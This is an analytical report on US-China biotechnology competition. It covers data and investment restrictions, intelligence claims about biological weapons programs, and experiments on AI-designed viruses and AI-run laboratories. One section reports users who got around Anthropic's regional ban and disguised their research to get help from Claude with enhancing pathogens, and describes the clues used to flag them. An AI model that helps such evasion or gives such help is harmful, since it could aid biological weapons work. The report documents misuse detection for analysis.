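China restricted access to its people's DNA long before the United States did. It issued its first rules on "human genetic resources" (human samples and the genetic data taken from them) in 1998, amid complaints that foreign researchers were taking Chinese families' DNA abroad. A stricter regulation followed in 2019, and a biosecurity law that took effect in 2021 gave the rules more force. Foreign organizations may not collect or store such samples in China, and may use them only in research with a Chinese partner, which generally needs official permission to send samples abroad. Under rules from 2023, a Chinese organization must also pass a security review before it gives foreigners genome data on more than 500 people.

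These rules bind Chinese companies too. In 2018, the science ministry published penalties for past violations by companies including BGI and WuXi AppTec, two of the companies that American lawmakers most distrust, and the British-Swedish drugmaker AstraZeneca. The Chinese rules can't be an answer to the American data rule, which came later. Mayer Brown traces the American rule to worry about what China's government could do with Americans' data, which suggests that it wasn't copied from the Chinese rules.

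Most of China's export controls on biology are similar to Western ones. Since 2002, exporters have needed a license to sell dangerous pathogens, toxins and equipment that could help make weapons. In December 2023, China also banned the export of cell-cloning and gene-editing technology for use in humans. That ban may have been as much a response to the scandal over He Jiankui, who announced in 2018 that he had created gene-edited babies, as to rivalry with the United States.

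In 2025, China did retaliate against an American company. On February 4, the day new American tariffs took effect, it put Illumina, the leading American maker of DNA sequencing machines, on its "unreliable entity list", accusing it of discriminating against Chinese companies. On March 4, when the United States raised the tariffs, China banned Illumina from selling its sequencers in the country. It eased the ban in November, during a trade truce. Given the dates, China was almost certainly responding to the tariffs, but Illumina was also a convenient target because Chinese laboratories could buy from MGI, a Chinese manufacturer, instead.

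China has responded to the American measures of 2026 mostly with words. Xinhua's *China voices firm opposition to U.S. proposal to expand outbound investment curbs* (2026) reports that the commerce ministry objected to the Treasury proposal two days after it appeared and reserved the right to take "corresponding measures". The ministry had promised "necessary measures" after the Pentagon listed the universities in July. China Daily's *Washington weaponizing blacklist by targeting biotech* (2026) reports that it promised countermeasures again in late October, when the United States added three Chinese biotechnology companies to a blacklist over alleged forced labor in Xinjiang. The ministry did not say in any of these cases what the measures would be.

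China has also tightened its rules on its companies' investments abroad. Geopolitechs' *The End of "Business Only" Overseas Expansion* describes a new regulation, intended partly to protect national security, with stronger penalties for investors who break those rules. The regulation is a counterpart to the American investment program, but it applies to overseas investment generally and is not a response specific to biotechnology.

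### Does biology have anything like the AI chip?

American controls on AI depend heavily on a narrow supply chain. Nvidia designs most of the leading AI chips, the Taiwanese company TSMC makes them, and only the Dutch company ASML builds the machines that print the finest circuits. Because chips are physical objects, officials can also require a license for each sale and estimate how many have reached China.

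American officials had trouble finding a similar chokepoint in biology. Rhodium Group's *Bessent Takes a Big Swing with Outbound Investment Controls* notes that earlier administrations often left biotechnology out of technology controls on the grounds that nobody knew how to define its chokepoints. Rhodium had expected the Treasury to start by asking investors to report biotechnology deals, so that officials could learn which ones were risky. Instead, the Treasury proposed banning broad categories, mostly without any technical limits. It did much the same even for AI, which has a better chokepoint, replacing its earlier computing-power thresholds with a ban on investment in Chinese companies that develop any AI system.

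Sequencing machines are the obvious candidate for export controls in biology, because Illumina led the world market for years. But American regulators let BGI buy Complete Genomics, a Californian sequencing company, in 2013, and MGI built its machines on that company's technology. China was able to ban Illumina's sequencers only because it had its own, and an American export ban on sequencers would now mostly help MGI. Supporters of investment controls can cite the Complete Genomics purchase as a good example of how foreign investment can move technology abroad.

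The United States has tried controlling more specialized instruments. In January 2025, the Commerce Department began requiring licenses to export certain advanced flow cytometers, which measure cells one at a time, and certain mass spectrometers, which identify molecules by their mass. Part of its reasoning was that data from these machines could be used to train AI models to design biological systems. This is the closest American equivalent in biology to export controls on chips, though instruments that laboratories already own can keep producing data for years.

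Chinese laboratories and factories also buy many of their best enzymes, filters and growth media from American and European companies. Restricting these supplies would give the United States more leverage than restricting sequencers, because customers use them up and have to reorder. But there are thousands of products and many suppliers, and Chinese companies already make substitutes for many of the products. The United States would need Europe and Japan to join any embargo. A shortage would also stop work on cancer drugs long before it stopped a small weapons program.

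In manufacturing, the United States depends on China more than the reverse. An American company that leaves a contractor like WuXi AppTec must move its process to another plant and show regulators that the drug hasn't changed. Raw materials are a bigger worry. China dominates the ingredients of amoxicillin. It also controls the key starting materials for 74 percent of the blood thinner heparin and 70 percent of the painkiller acetaminophen, according to Mayer Brown. Heparin comes from pig intestines, so China's control over its supply depends partly on the country's enormous pork industry.

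China could do serious harm by withholding such ingredients, but it would mainly hurt patients, and buyers would immediately start paying for other suppliers. American controls on AI chips are more targeted because they can slow the construction of Chinese data centers without harming patients there.

The NIH can close a biological database to new users in China, but it can't erase copies that people there have already downloaded. Those copies can be reused indefinitely, so restrictions mainly affect access to new data.

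### Would the restrictions work, and at what cost?

Supporters of the restrictions make a stronger case about dependence than about weapons. A country that relies on a rival for antibiotics is vulnerable in a war, even if the rival has never considered biological weapons. Jason Kelly, head of the American company Ginkgo Bioworks, argues in the Select Committee on the CCP's *Endorsements Roll In for Select Committee’s Biotech Policy Recommendations* (2026) that the United States should protect its advanced laboratories now because rebuilding them during a conflict would cost far more. Kelly has a commercial interest in that conclusion, but his argument doesn't depend on it.

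Investment bans are a poor remedy for this problem because stopping an American fund from investing in a Shanghai cancer-drug company doesn't create a second source of amoxicillin. The BIOSECURE Act is better suited because it gives federal contractors a reason to find other suppliers, though it concerns equipment and services more than generic pills.

The military argument for restrictions is that American money and expertise could help the Chinese army. In December 2021, the Commerce Department restricted exports to China's Academy of Military Medical Sciences and 11 of its institutes, saying they used biotechnology to support the military, including work on "purported brain-control weaponry". Limits on dealing with an army's own research institutes are easy to defend, but they are far narrower than a ban on investing in companies that make antibodies.

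The US Treasury's *Outbound Investment Security Program Regulations* (2026) refers to the "intangible benefits" that often come with American investment, such as advice and useful contacts. This helps explain why the proposal would ban equity deals but allow licensing, since an investor with a board seat has more reason to share know-how than a customer does. But a large drugmaker that licenses a Chinese drug also brings expertise in trials and sales, and much more money than an investor does. According to Lee, Chinese companies signed licensing deals worth a record $60 billion in the first quarter of 2026. Because it exempts licensing, the proposal would leave their main source of foreign money almost untouched.

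Companies, investors and patient groups want the Treasury to scale the proposal back, as Owens (2026) reports in *Pharma, biotechs push back on Trump's investment regulation*. They have a good argument about competition, because European drugmakers could still buy shares in the Chinese companies that Americans would have to avoid. For this reason, Rhodium expects the United States to press its trading partners to adopt similar rules. C4IP (2026), a group that lobbies for strong patent rights, supports the Treasury's security goals but warns that the proposal could unintentionally harm American biotechnology.

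The harm from restricting research is less visible. Scott Moore and Abigail Coplin, two academics who study China, argued in *Closing the U.S. to Chinese Biotech Would Do Far More Harm* (ChinaFile, 2022) that biotechnology relies more on international collaboration than other advanced industries do. The American lead in influential papers makes their argument harder to dismiss as a Chinese talking point. A ban on co-authorship also cuts American scientists off from a country that runs nearly a third of the world's new clinical trials.

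Chinese officials and state media object strongly to the proposed US curbs, but also suggest that they would do China little harm. Xinhua's *Washington's proposed new China curbs could deal costly blow for U.S. businesses* (2026) argues that the United States would mainly hurt itself, and business leaders quoted in People's Daily's *Proposed US investment curbs slammed* (2026) say the curbs won't reduce China's appeal. If that were entirely true, China would have little reason to object so strongly. More likely, young Chinese companies would lose some useful investors, while the industry as a whole would carry on with licensing income, state money and the Hong Kong stock market. Nobody can measure the effect yet, because the biotechnology ban doesn't exist and the BIOSECURE Act's bans haven't begun.

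### A spiral, or one side restricting?

The theory predicted that restrictions would lead to counter-restrictions. The chip industry provides a clear example. In December 2024, the United States tightened its controls on chip exports, and the next day China banned exports to the United States of gallium and germanium, which are used to make chips. Restrictions in biotechnology have not followed this pattern.

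| Date | Measure | What prompted it, on the public evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1998 to 2023 | China controls human genetic resources | Complaints about foreign researchers, not an American restriction |
| December 2021 | US restricts exports to Chinese military medical institutes | Alleged work for the Chinese army |
| February and March 2025 | China blacklists Illumina, then bans its sequencers | American tariffs that took effect on the same days |
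| April 2025 | US restricts transfers of biological data | Fear of what China could do with the data |
| December 2025 | US passes the BIOSECURE and COINS Acts | Long campaigns in Congress over security and dependence |
| June 2026 | Pentagon lists WuXi AppTec | A request from Republican leaders, and alleged indirect military ties |
| July 2026 | Pentagon lists Fudan and Shanghai Jiao Tong | Fear of technology transfer |
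| October 2026 | Treasury proposes a ban on biotechnology investment | Pressure from Congress after a surge in Chinese drug deals |
| October 2026 | China protests and reserves the right to respond | The Treasury proposal |

The Illumina ban is the only entry in which one side restricted biotechnology soon after a specific hostile act by the other, and that act was a tariff. This evidence fits the prediction poorly. American officials mostly responded to China's commercial success and to what they feared China might do. In May 2026, Moolenaar wrote to the Treasury secretary that American money was fueling China's rise in pharmaceuticals, and the proposed ban came five months later.

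The American restrictions also have domestic motives. In *Moolenaar* (2026), a press release from the Select Committee on the CCP, Moolenaar welcomed the Treasury proposal because, he argued, American laboratories were standing empty while American companies boosted China's industry. This argument about jobs and investment fits the administration's wider trade policy. According to Greenberg Traurig's *2 Tracks, 1 Enterprise Strategy*, that policy includes tariffs of up to 100 percent on patented drugs, with a lower rate for companies that agree to manufacture in the United States.

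Some supporters do see themselves as answering China. The investor Joe Lonsdale, who also endorsed the committee's work, wants Chinese companies that sell drugs in America to be treated as American companies are in China. If reciprocity is the real motive, the spiral is slow, and China's rules on genetic material were one of its early steps. But the main American measures don't match the Chinese rules or lapse if China drops them, as reciprocal measures would.

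American restrictions can also grow without any Chinese move, because a listing under one rule can trigger restrictions under others. When the Pentagon lists a biotechnology company as a military company, the BIOSECURE Act will bar it from federal business. Under the Treasury proposal, the same listing would prohibit investments that Americans previously only had to report. The National Science Foundation, which funds much of American basic research, announced in July 2026 that it would bar its grantees from working with listed companies. Adding one company to the list may therefore set off several bans, which a Chinese observer could easily mistake for a coordinated campaign.

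China's restraint is harder to explain, and it may not last. China has reasons to protect the truce, since its drug companies earn a great deal from American customers and its government keeps appealing to the understanding between Trump and Xi. An embargo on drug ingredients would also prove American hawks right about the danger of depending on China. The Treasury's final rule, due by March 13, 2027, will be a better test of whether China will retaliate than anything so far. If China responds with limits on biological data, drug ingredients or licensing, that would be the first clear case of one biotechnology restriction prompting another.

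## Claims about weapons programs: intelligence, accusations and perceptions

The US government says Russia and North Korea have offensive biological weapons programs. It is less certain about Iran and China, but says some of their research raises concerns. Russia and China also accuse the United States of secret biological weapons work, though few other governments have supported these accusations. In September 2026, the AI company Anthropic reported that scientists had hidden their locations while asking its chatbot, Claude, for help with dangerous biology. Despite these suspicions, there is no public evidence that any government has recently started a weapons program in response to a rival's biological research.

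### What American officials say about four countries

American officials make these claims mainly in two public documents. The State Department writes the first, a yearly report to Congress on whether countries are keeping their arms control agreements, and the director of national intelligence has to agree to it. The latest public edition appears to be the U.S. State Department's *Adherence to and Compliance with Arms Control, Nonproliferation, and Disarmament Agreements* (2025), which covers 2024. The report is due each April 15, according to PolicyRisk's *Annual Report to Congress*, so the next edition seems to be overdue. The second is the intelligence agencies' annual threat assessment, which the director released on March 18, according to ODNI's *DNI Gabbard Releases 2026 Annual Threat Assessment of the U.S. Intelligence Community* (2026). The National Institute for Public Policy has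 reprinted the assessment's passages on weapons.

In the compliance report, a "violation" means the United States has concluded that a country broke a treaty. A "compliance concern" means officials think a country may have broken one, but the facts or the law are too uncertain to decide. A biological warfare program is an effort, approved by a country's leaders, to acquire or keep germs or toxins for possible use as weapons. A scientist working without that approval wouldn't count.

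| Country | Compliance report, April 2025 | Threat assessment, March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| **Russia** | Has an offensive biological program; violates the BWC | Continues to develop new chemical and biological weapons capabilities |
| **North Korea** | Has an offensive biological program; violates the BWC | Continues to pursue highly infectious or contagious pathogens |
| **Iran** | Raises concerns; has not abandoned its intention to do offensive research | Had the same intention before the war of 2026 |
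| **China** | Raises concerns; may not have eliminated an older program | Probably has chemical and biological weapons capabilities that threaten US forces |

State Department officials say that Russia absorbed the Soviet program instead of dismantling it, and that it can now make and use biological agents "to support a range of military objectives". Their main recent example is a costly renovation of a defense ministry institute in Sergiyev Posad, where Soviet scientists turned viruses into weapons. A country that wanted only vaccines might also renovate its virus laboratories. Russia's secrecy is more incriminating. It has never declared its defense ministry's sites to other BWC members, and it has made disclosing information about the old Soviet program a crime. The public report gives no direct evidence of a weapon or a production line, though the classified annexes may.

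North Korea joined the BWC in 1987 and has filed no declaration since 1990. The State Department believes it has had biological weapons capabilities since at least the 1960s, which would mean the program didn't begin as a response to AI or to modern American biotechnology. The department also believes North Korea could probably deliver germs or toxins with sprayers and poison pens. Officials say it can edit genes with tools such as CRISPR, a judgment based partly on claims by North Korea's own academy of sciences.

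The finding on Iran is harder to interpret. Officials say Iran could turn legitimate research into production of lethal agents if its leaders asked. They say they don't know whether those leaders ordered anyone to preserve this option, and that they have difficulty telling some of Iran's permitted work from work the treaty would forbid. Many countries with a modern drug industry have the same option. An intention to do offensive research would set Iran apart, but the public report gives little evidence of that beyond military-linked work on toxins and bioregulators (substances that control functions of the body).

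### China's past program and its use of AI

The American case against China covers both past and current activity. The State Department says China had an offensive program from the 1950s to at least the late 1980s and reportedly made weapons from anthrax, plague and botulinum toxin, among others. China joined the BWC in 1984, so if those dates are right, it violated the treaty for several years. Officials say they don't have enough information to tell whether China destroyed any weapons it made.

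The current concern is research by Chinese military medical institutions, which in 2024 worked on toxins and biotechnology with possible uses in weapons. China's yearly declarations leave out its research on marine toxins. Some of this work could be defensive or medical, and the State Department doesn't say that China has a biological weapons program today.

It does say that China "probably is capable" of using publicly available AI tools to advance work related to biological weapons. This is a judgment about what China could do, and doesn't mean that American officials have seen a Chinese weapons scientist use AI. The same could be said of Canada or South Korea, which also have good biologists and access to public AI tools. Officials also judge that China probably can't make complex scientific equipment without Western innovation, which would limit what it could do with the AI.

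China says it complies with the BWC and has never had an active biological weapons program, according to the Arms Control Association's *Chemical and Biological Weapons Status at a Glance*. This contradicts the American account of its past and the suspicion about its present. China has been more open about chemical weapons. In 1997, it declared that it had once had a small offensive chemical program, and international inspectors have since confirmed that it dismantled the program. The BWC has no inspectors to check China's claims about biological weapons.

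The two governments haven't settled the matter by talking either. In 2021, for the first time in four years, Chinese officials refused to meet American officials about suspected violations, according to The Washington Times (2021). They refused again the next year (The Washington Times, 2022). The refusals gave American officials no reason to be less suspicious, though a country with nothing to hide might also refuse to discuss an accusation it considers insulting.

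### Do changes in the wording mean anything?

The list of accused countries has changed a good deal. The Arms Control Association reported that an edition covering 2002 and 2003 named six countries, including Cuba and Syria. According to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, the biological section covered only Russia in 2018 but included other countries again a year later. Officials seem to have changed their minds about how much to include or how sure they were, since countries probably didn't start and stop weapons programs on that schedule.

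Small changes in wording can also mislead. In 2020, American officials wrote that China had engaged in activities with "potential" military applications, but they dropped that word in 2021. The Washington Times took this as a sign of new intelligence and suggested that a Chinese military doctor who had defected might be the source. But "potential" was back in the 2024 edition and remains in the 2025 one. By the newspaper's reasoning, its return should mean the evidence had weakened. It seems more likely that officials were trying different ways to describe the same uncertain judgment.

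*The State Department’s Compliance Report Plays the Blame Game*, from the Federation of American Scientists, criticized the 2020 edition as a whole for offering little evidence. Intelligence agencies have good reasons to protect their sources, but they have also accused countries that probably had no program and missed large programs elsewhere. The findings on Russia and North Korea deserve more weight than the others because officials have committed themselves to a definite conclusion. But they still come from a rival government, and outsiders can't check them.

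### Poison for one person

The threat assessment often treats chemical and biological weapons as one category, which makes parts of it easy to misread. The agencies say China "probably possesses CBW [chemical and biological weapons] capabilities", but they don't say how much of this capability is biological. They also say Russian scientists are developing new chemical and biological weapons, but their examples are nerve agents used in assassination attempts and chemicals used against Ukrainian troops.

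In one passage that is more specific about biology, the agencies say China, North Korea and Russia "probably maintain the knowledge and capability" to produce and use traditional germs and toxins. Knowledge can outlast a program by decades, so this assessment could be true even if China ended its program long ago.

The agencies add that most states with such programs developed the weapons for small-scale uses such as targeted killings and special operations. A recent case fits this description. In February 2026, European governments said that Alexei Navalny, the Russian opposition leader who died in prison in 2024, had been poisoned with epibatidine. *Breaking (Bad) Biotech* (Giordano, 2026) describes epibatidine as a potent neurotoxin from poison dart frogs. Toxins fall under both the chemical and the biological weapons treaties. Stricker (2026) writes that the United States accepted the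 European finding as credible, and she wants international inspectors to visit suspected Russian chemical weapons sites.

If states want these weapons mainly for such purposes, one state's program gives its rivals little reason to build their own. Britain, for instance, would need good doctors, detectives and border guards to protect it from Russian poisoners, and having its own stock of frog toxin wouldn't make it any safer.

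The agencies expect competition and governments' perceptions of threats to keep pushing states to expand and test weapons of mass destruction, and they give Chinese, Russian and North Korean nuclear forces as examples. They use the term "security dilemma" about satellites, predicting that American efforts to make satellites safer will probably encourage rivals to seek new weapons. Their passages on biology, however, list capabilities and likely uses without identifying an American action that Russia or North Korea is responding to.

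### The accusations against American laboratories

Russia has for years accused the United States of developing biological weapons in former Soviet republics. After the Soviet Union collapsed, the Pentagon began paying to secure dangerous materials there, and it later helped Ukraine, Georgia and other countries improve laboratories that track human and animal disease. The laboratories handle dangerous germs and receive American military money, which a suspicious government could cite as evidence of a weapons program.

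In March 2022, weeks after invading Ukraine, Russia claimed that the United States was running a weapons program in Ukrainian laboratories. It later filed a formal complaint with the UN Security Council under Article VI of the BWC. No state had used that procedure before, according to the encyclopedia entry *Biological Weapons Convention*, which calls the claim a "debunked" conspiracy theory.

The UN's disarmament chief said she was not aware of any biological weapons program in Ukraine, and other governments gave Russia little support. When Russia asked the Security Council in November 2022 to set up an investigation, only China voted with it. The United States, Britain and France voted against, and the other ten members abstained. The abstentions don't show what those ten believed about the laboratories.

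China has made accusations of its own. Biberman recounts in *US-China Rivalry in the Age of Weaponizable Biotechnology* that Chinese officials and state media suggested during the pandemic that COVID-19 might have leaked from a US Army laboratory. She thinks they wanted to distract people from unpopular policies at home. The US military then ran a secret campaign in the Philippines to discredit Sinovac, a Chinese vaccine, at the height of the pandemic. The campaign may have led to deaths if it put people off being vaccinated. This is a clear case of one side responding to the other over biology, but both were using propaganda, not building weapons.

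It is hard to know whether the accusers believe what they say. A government faces a security dilemma if it sincerely fears American laboratories, but not if it invented the charge to justify an invasion. Russian leaders may both fear the laboratories and invent charges about them. In 2017, Vladimir Putin complained that foreigners were collecting biological samples from Russia's ethnic groups, after the US Air Force sought tissue samples from Russians for what it called research on joints and muscles. The request doesn't show an intent to build weapons, but a leader who already suspected the Air Force might not have believed its explanation.

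False accusations can also affect the country that makes them. The KGB's briefings about a secret American program may have helped some Soviet weapons scientists justify their work. Russian officials who now repeat the claims about Ukraine could be giving scientists in their own laboratories the same excuse.

### What Chinese officers have written about biology

Americans who worry about China's intentions often quote Chinese military writers. Biberman traces this writing to 2005, when Guo Jiwei, a doctor at a military hospital, predicted that armies would use biotechnology to subdue enemies with injuries that were precise, reversible and "merciful". In 2015, He Fuchu, the president of the Academy of Military Medical Sciences, called biotechnology a new "strategic commanding height" and imagined weapons based on it. In 2017, Zhang Shibo, a retired general who had led China's National Defense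 University, wrote of possible "specific ethnic genetic attacks".

The university's textbook, *Science of Military Strategy*, shows a similar change. The 2013 edition didn't mention biotechnology. The 2017 edition had a section on biology as a domain of military struggle, and the 2020 edition placed biology among the most important areas of competition between great powers. It listed ways biology could cause harm, including new biological weapons, large epidemics and ethnic genetic attacks.

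These writings show that senior Chinese officers think biology will matter in war, but not that China has decided to build biological weapons. The textbook's list also includes terrorism, climate change and natural disasters, so it reads more like a survey of dangers than a list of things the army wants. American officials publish similar warnings. In 2016, the US director of national intelligence named gene editing as a technology that could produce new weapons of mass destruction, and a Chinese analyst could have quoted that as a sign of American interest in such weapons.

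The article by He Fuchu, a senior Chinese military scientist, is the best evidence that the American and Chinese militaries influence each other. According to Biberman, He Fuchu was struck that DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency, had opened a biotechnology office. DARPA presents the office's work as protecting troops and improving medicine, among other things, but he concluded from it that biology was becoming a contest between great powers. This is how a security dilemma is supposed to begin, although one article can't show how the Chinese army responded.

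Biberman considered three explanations of what China is doing: peaceful work only, peaceful and defensive work, or offensive work as well. She concluded that public evidence is too thin to settle on any of them. The closest she finds to direct evidence of offensive work comes from Steven Quay, a biotechnology executive. He told a Senate subcommittee in 2022 that he had found traces of engineered Nipah virus, which is often fatal, in genetic data published by the Wuhan Institute of Virology. He inferred that scientists there had worked on it without enough protection. Biberman points out that even if he is right, this would be evidence of recklessness, not necessarily of an intent to make a weapon.

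### Enhanced soldiers

American officials have also claimed that China is trying to enhance its soldiers. In December 2020, John Ratcliffe, then director of national intelligence, wrote in *The Wall Street Journal* that China had run tests on members of its army in the hope of giving them "biologically enhanced capabilities". He offered no evidence in the article and didn't explain what sort of enhancement he meant.

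The documented work is much more ordinary. The genomics company BGI worked with the Chinese military on hearing loss and altitude sickness in soldiers, according to a Reuters investigation that Biberman cites. Altitude sickness is a practical problem for China's army, which has troops high in the Himalayas. Many of China's trials of CRISPR gene editing in people took place at the army's General Hospital, but military hospitals in China also treat civilians, so a trial's location is weak evidence of its purpose. Nobody has published evidence that China has genetically altered soldiers to make them stronger or braver.

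Such claims could still become a reason to compete. CNAS's *Promethean Rivalry* (2025) lists military biotechnology among the subjects on which the United States and China have poor prospects for cooperation, and warns of a race to the bottom in ethical standards. An American general who thinks China is building super-soldiers could make a strong argument for trying the same, even without proof. Such a race would be about performance and medicine, so it could happen without either country breaking the BWC.

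### What Anthropic and Google saw

AI companies can see some research at the planning stage because scientists describe it to the companies' models. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers misuse that the company stopped between December 2025 and August 2026, including cyberattacks, surveillance and conventional weapons as well as biology. Anthropic describes the cases as its most notable rather than typical, so they can't show how often such requests occur.

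*How to Defend Against AI-Designed Viruses* (Kaelber, 2026) reports five cases of users who hid their countries while asking for help to enhance germs or toxins. According to *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons* (Volz), the users were scientists who had got around Anthropic's ban on access from certain regions and disguised the purpose of their research. Anthropic closed the accounts but didn't name the scientists, their institutions or their countries, partly because it was unsure what they were trying to do.

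In one case, a scientist wanted help with a grant application for gain-of-function research on a mosquito-borne virus. Such research can lead to vaccines, but it can also make a virus more harmful. Anthropic could tell that a military institute was meant to do the work, but Jacob Klein, its head of threat intelligence, told Volz that the company didn't know whether anyone intended to turn the results into a weapon.

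Nathan Paxton of the Nuclear Threat Initiative says Anthropic judged users' intent by combining technical and social clues. The technical clues included whether a germ could cause a pandemic. The social ones included the user's country, the credibility of the institution and attempts to hide the user's identity or location. Blocking users on such clues is reasonable even when the evidence is weak, because wrongly banning a vaccine researcher does limited harm, while helping a weapons scientist could do a great deal.

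The same clues are much less useful for deciding whether a state has a weapons program. In a country where Claude is blocked, even a scientist working on an ordinary drug would have to hide their location to use it. Someone doing legitimate research might also disguise it after the safeguards rejected an honest question. The link to a military institute is more worrying, but armies also do biodefense research, as the American projects of 2001 showed. The cases also don't show approval by any country's leaders, which the State Department's definition of a program requires.

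Two former American officials who read the report before its release went further than Anthropic. Andrew Weber, who was responsible for biological defense at the Pentagon, described the cases as "chilling examples of state-sponsored biological weapons developers" using AI. He also said that Russia, China and North Korea "continue to develop prohibited biological weapons", which is a stronger claim about China than the State Department has made. Susan Monarez, who briefly led the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, saw evidence that bad actors were covertly trying to use AI to build pathogens. Both may know things they can't publish, but Klein's uncertainty is easier to defend on the public evidence.

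Anthropic's cases on conventional weapons show how hard it is to tell whether a state is involved, even when the purpose is obvious. Anthropic placed three cases in China, two in Russia and one in Yemen. One Russian group was designing a swarm of attack drones and claimed to have money from the defense ministry. Anthropic couldn't verify the claim and concluded that the group was probably a team of freelancers. Inferring a government program from an ambiguous biology question is riskier still, since even engineers openly designing weapons may not work for a government.

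Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* described a single case, in which a user tried to produce a guide to developing a biological weapon, according to Paxton. The purpose there was less ambiguous, but one person writing a guide is more likely to be a would-be terrorist or a crank than to be working for a government, which would have its own experts.

### Could the AI race change how China sees American biology?

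Paxton thinks the main danger may come from how governments see each other, regardless of what AI can do in a laboratory. His argument, published by the Nuclear Threat Initiative on the day of the September 2026 summit between Trump and Xi, starts from the premise that a dual-use tool is weak evidence of its user's intent. A state's interest in biological weapons depends on its wider strategy and can change when its rivalries change.

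He then cites Robert Jervis, whose work on misperception found that leaders tend to assume the worst about a rival, and that suspicion in one area spreads to others. American politicians and AI executives want to keep their lead in AI and to stop China from sharing in the gains. Some prominent people also say AI has a 10 to 25 percent chance of ending humanity. A Chinese leader who heard both messages might conclude that the United States wanted sole control of something extremely dangerous. That leader might then suspect American intentions in biology too, even if nothing had changed in American laboratories.

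Each step is plausible, but Paxton presents the argument as a possibility and cites no Chinese official who has reasoned this way. He Fuchu was reacting to an American office for biotechnology, not to American AI. China's complaints about biotechnology restrictions have mostly concerned trade. Private discussions may be franker, but the public record doesn't yet show that fear of American AI has made China fear American biological weapons.

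The evidence for this is slightly better on the American side. The State Department mentioned China's AI tools in its section on biological weapons, thereby treating a general strength in AI as relevant to a specific suspicion about biology. But it did so in one cautious sentence, and its finding on China remained a concern, not a violation. If future editions upgrade that finding and cite only China's progress in AI, Paxton's argument will look much stronger.

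Cross and Carus's observation about Russia's accusations is the main reason to doubt that such suspicion would lead to weapons. No country is known to have started a biological weapons program in response to the supposed American laboratories. Paxton notes that the weapons are slow and unpredictable, which gives a frightened government good reasons to respond in another way. For his argument to hold, AI would also have to make the weapons faster and more predictable, or leaders would at least have to believe that it had.

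### Has anyone answered in kind?

The third prediction was that governments would see defensive work as weapons work and respond with similar work. Plenty of evidence supports the first part. American officials say they struggle to distinguish Iran's biodefense from forbidden research, and they list Chinese military toxin research as a concern. Russia describes disease laboratories in Ukraine as weapons laboratories, though it may not believe this.

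Governments have mostly responded in other ways. In May 2024, the United States sanctioned three Russian government bodies and four companies over chemical and biological weapons. It had already restricted exports to China's Academy of Military Medical Sciences and related institutes, which The Washington Times (2025) describes as the main Chinese military organizations responsible for biological defense. Russia complained to the Security Council, and China denied the charges and declined to meet. None of these steps would create a new biological threat for a rival.

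China's military research is one possible exception. In 2019, four years after He's article about the Pentagon, China placed the Academy of Military Medical Sciences directly under the army's main research academy, which brought medical and military science closer together. If He's worries helped cause that change, an American research office contributed to a Chinese military response in the same field. But the Chinese army was reorganizing much of its research at the time, and closer supervision of a medical academy falls far short of a weapons program.

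Russia is the more serious candidate because American officials allege that it has an active program, not merely suspicious research. Its leaders could be enlarging the program because they fear American biodefense, but American officials say Russia inherited the program from the Soviet Union and never gave it up. If they are right, American biodefense after 2001 can't have started the program, although it may have helped Russian generals argue for the new buildings at Sergiyev Posad. A decision made in Moscow today could stay secret for years, as the Soviet expansion of the 1970s did.

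## Experiments: what AI adds to biological capability, and for whom

AI helps people a great deal with biology problems they can solve at a computer. It has helped less with laboratory work in trials, but those trials tested models from 2025 that newer ones have since replaced. No published trial has compared experienced laboratory teams with and without AI, which is the comparison that would matter most for an arms race. So the experiments don't yet show that the country with the best AI would also have the most effective biological weapons.

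The answer would affect how easily rivals can hold back, since much weaker suspicions could start a race if AI made the weapons effective.

### Viruses designed by AI

In the most striking result so far, King, Driscoll and colleagues (2026) used AI models trained on DNA to write complete genomes for bacteriophages, or phages, which are viruses that infect bacteria (*Generative design of bacteriophages with genome language models*). They started from a well-studied phage that infects the gut bacterium *E. coli*, tested about 300 designs in the laboratory and got 16 working viruses. That success rate of about 5 percent is notable because a single mutation can ruin even the simplest genome.

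One of the new phages packaged its DNA with a protein from a distant relative of the original phage. A mixture of the new phages overcame strains of *E. coli* that had become resistant to the original, so doctors may one day use viruses like these against infections that antibiotics can't cure.

Designing these phages is still far from making a weapon. Scientific American's *Scientists are using AI to design new viruses. Should they be?* reports that the phages were more than 90 percent similar to existing ones, and that the model hadn't been trained on viruses that infect plants or animals. The team also had a good template and could safely test hundreds of designs that failed. *Newly created viruses are a warning* (Guerra, 2026) says that AI can't yet design viruses that infect humans, and that even the phages required elite scientists with state-of-the-art equipment. The experiment shows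 that AI can design phages, but we can't tell how much time it saves because there was no comparison group working without AI.

The paper caused alarm in August and September 2026, although the team had first posted it in September 2025. The model is open source, and others have adapted it for new tasks. Later models may well do better, but Allison Berke of the research organization RAND told Scientific American that experts can't say whether the first signs of an ability to design viruses would lead to full ability within six months or a year.

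Some signs suggest that progress will be uneven. *AIxBio Horizon Scan* (Teran, 2026), a review of AI in biology for the Nuclear Threat Initiative, finds that biological models are still poor at predicting how mutations affect viruses. Research on AI design of whole genomes is also scarce. CAS, an organization that indexes chemical research, found 88 documents on AI design of DNA, but only eight dealt with whole genomes or chromosomes.

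### Laboratories run by AI

Researchers can't know whether a design works until they test it, and AI has begun to direct the testing too. OpenAI's *GPT‑5 lowers the cost of cell-free protein synthesis* (2026) describes an experiment with Ginkgo Bioworks to find a cheaper mixture for making proteins outside living cells. Ginkgo has a robotic laboratory that customers can run over the internet. GPT-5 proposed a batch of mixtures, software checked that the robots could make them, the robots ran the tests, and GPT-5 used the results to plan the next batch.

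*Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer* reports that the system tested more than 36,000 mixtures over six rounds. The best one made protein 40 percent more cheaply than the previous record, with a 27 percent higher yield. Setting the record took three rounds and two months once GPT-5 had a computer, a web browser and the relevant papers.

The comparison was with the best earlier result, not with human scientists using the same robots. Some of the gain may therefore have come from running 36,000 tests rather than from the AI's planning. In 2026, Ginkgo's chief executive, Jason Kelly, planned a contest that would better separate these two effects. According to The Information's *Inside the Drama Behind a Biology Contest*, he wanted a top scientist to compete with OpenAI's latest models at making a variety of proteins.

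OpenAI acknowledges that it tested only one protein in one system, and that people still had to handle materials and improve the procedures. It has since released several stronger models, but laboratories have changed more slowly. Teran's experts said that cloud laboratories can automate particular procedures but can't switch between tasks as a human researcher can. The title of Sisson's (2026) report, *Robots run the experiments. Grad students fix them from bed*, suggests how much human help automated experiments still require.

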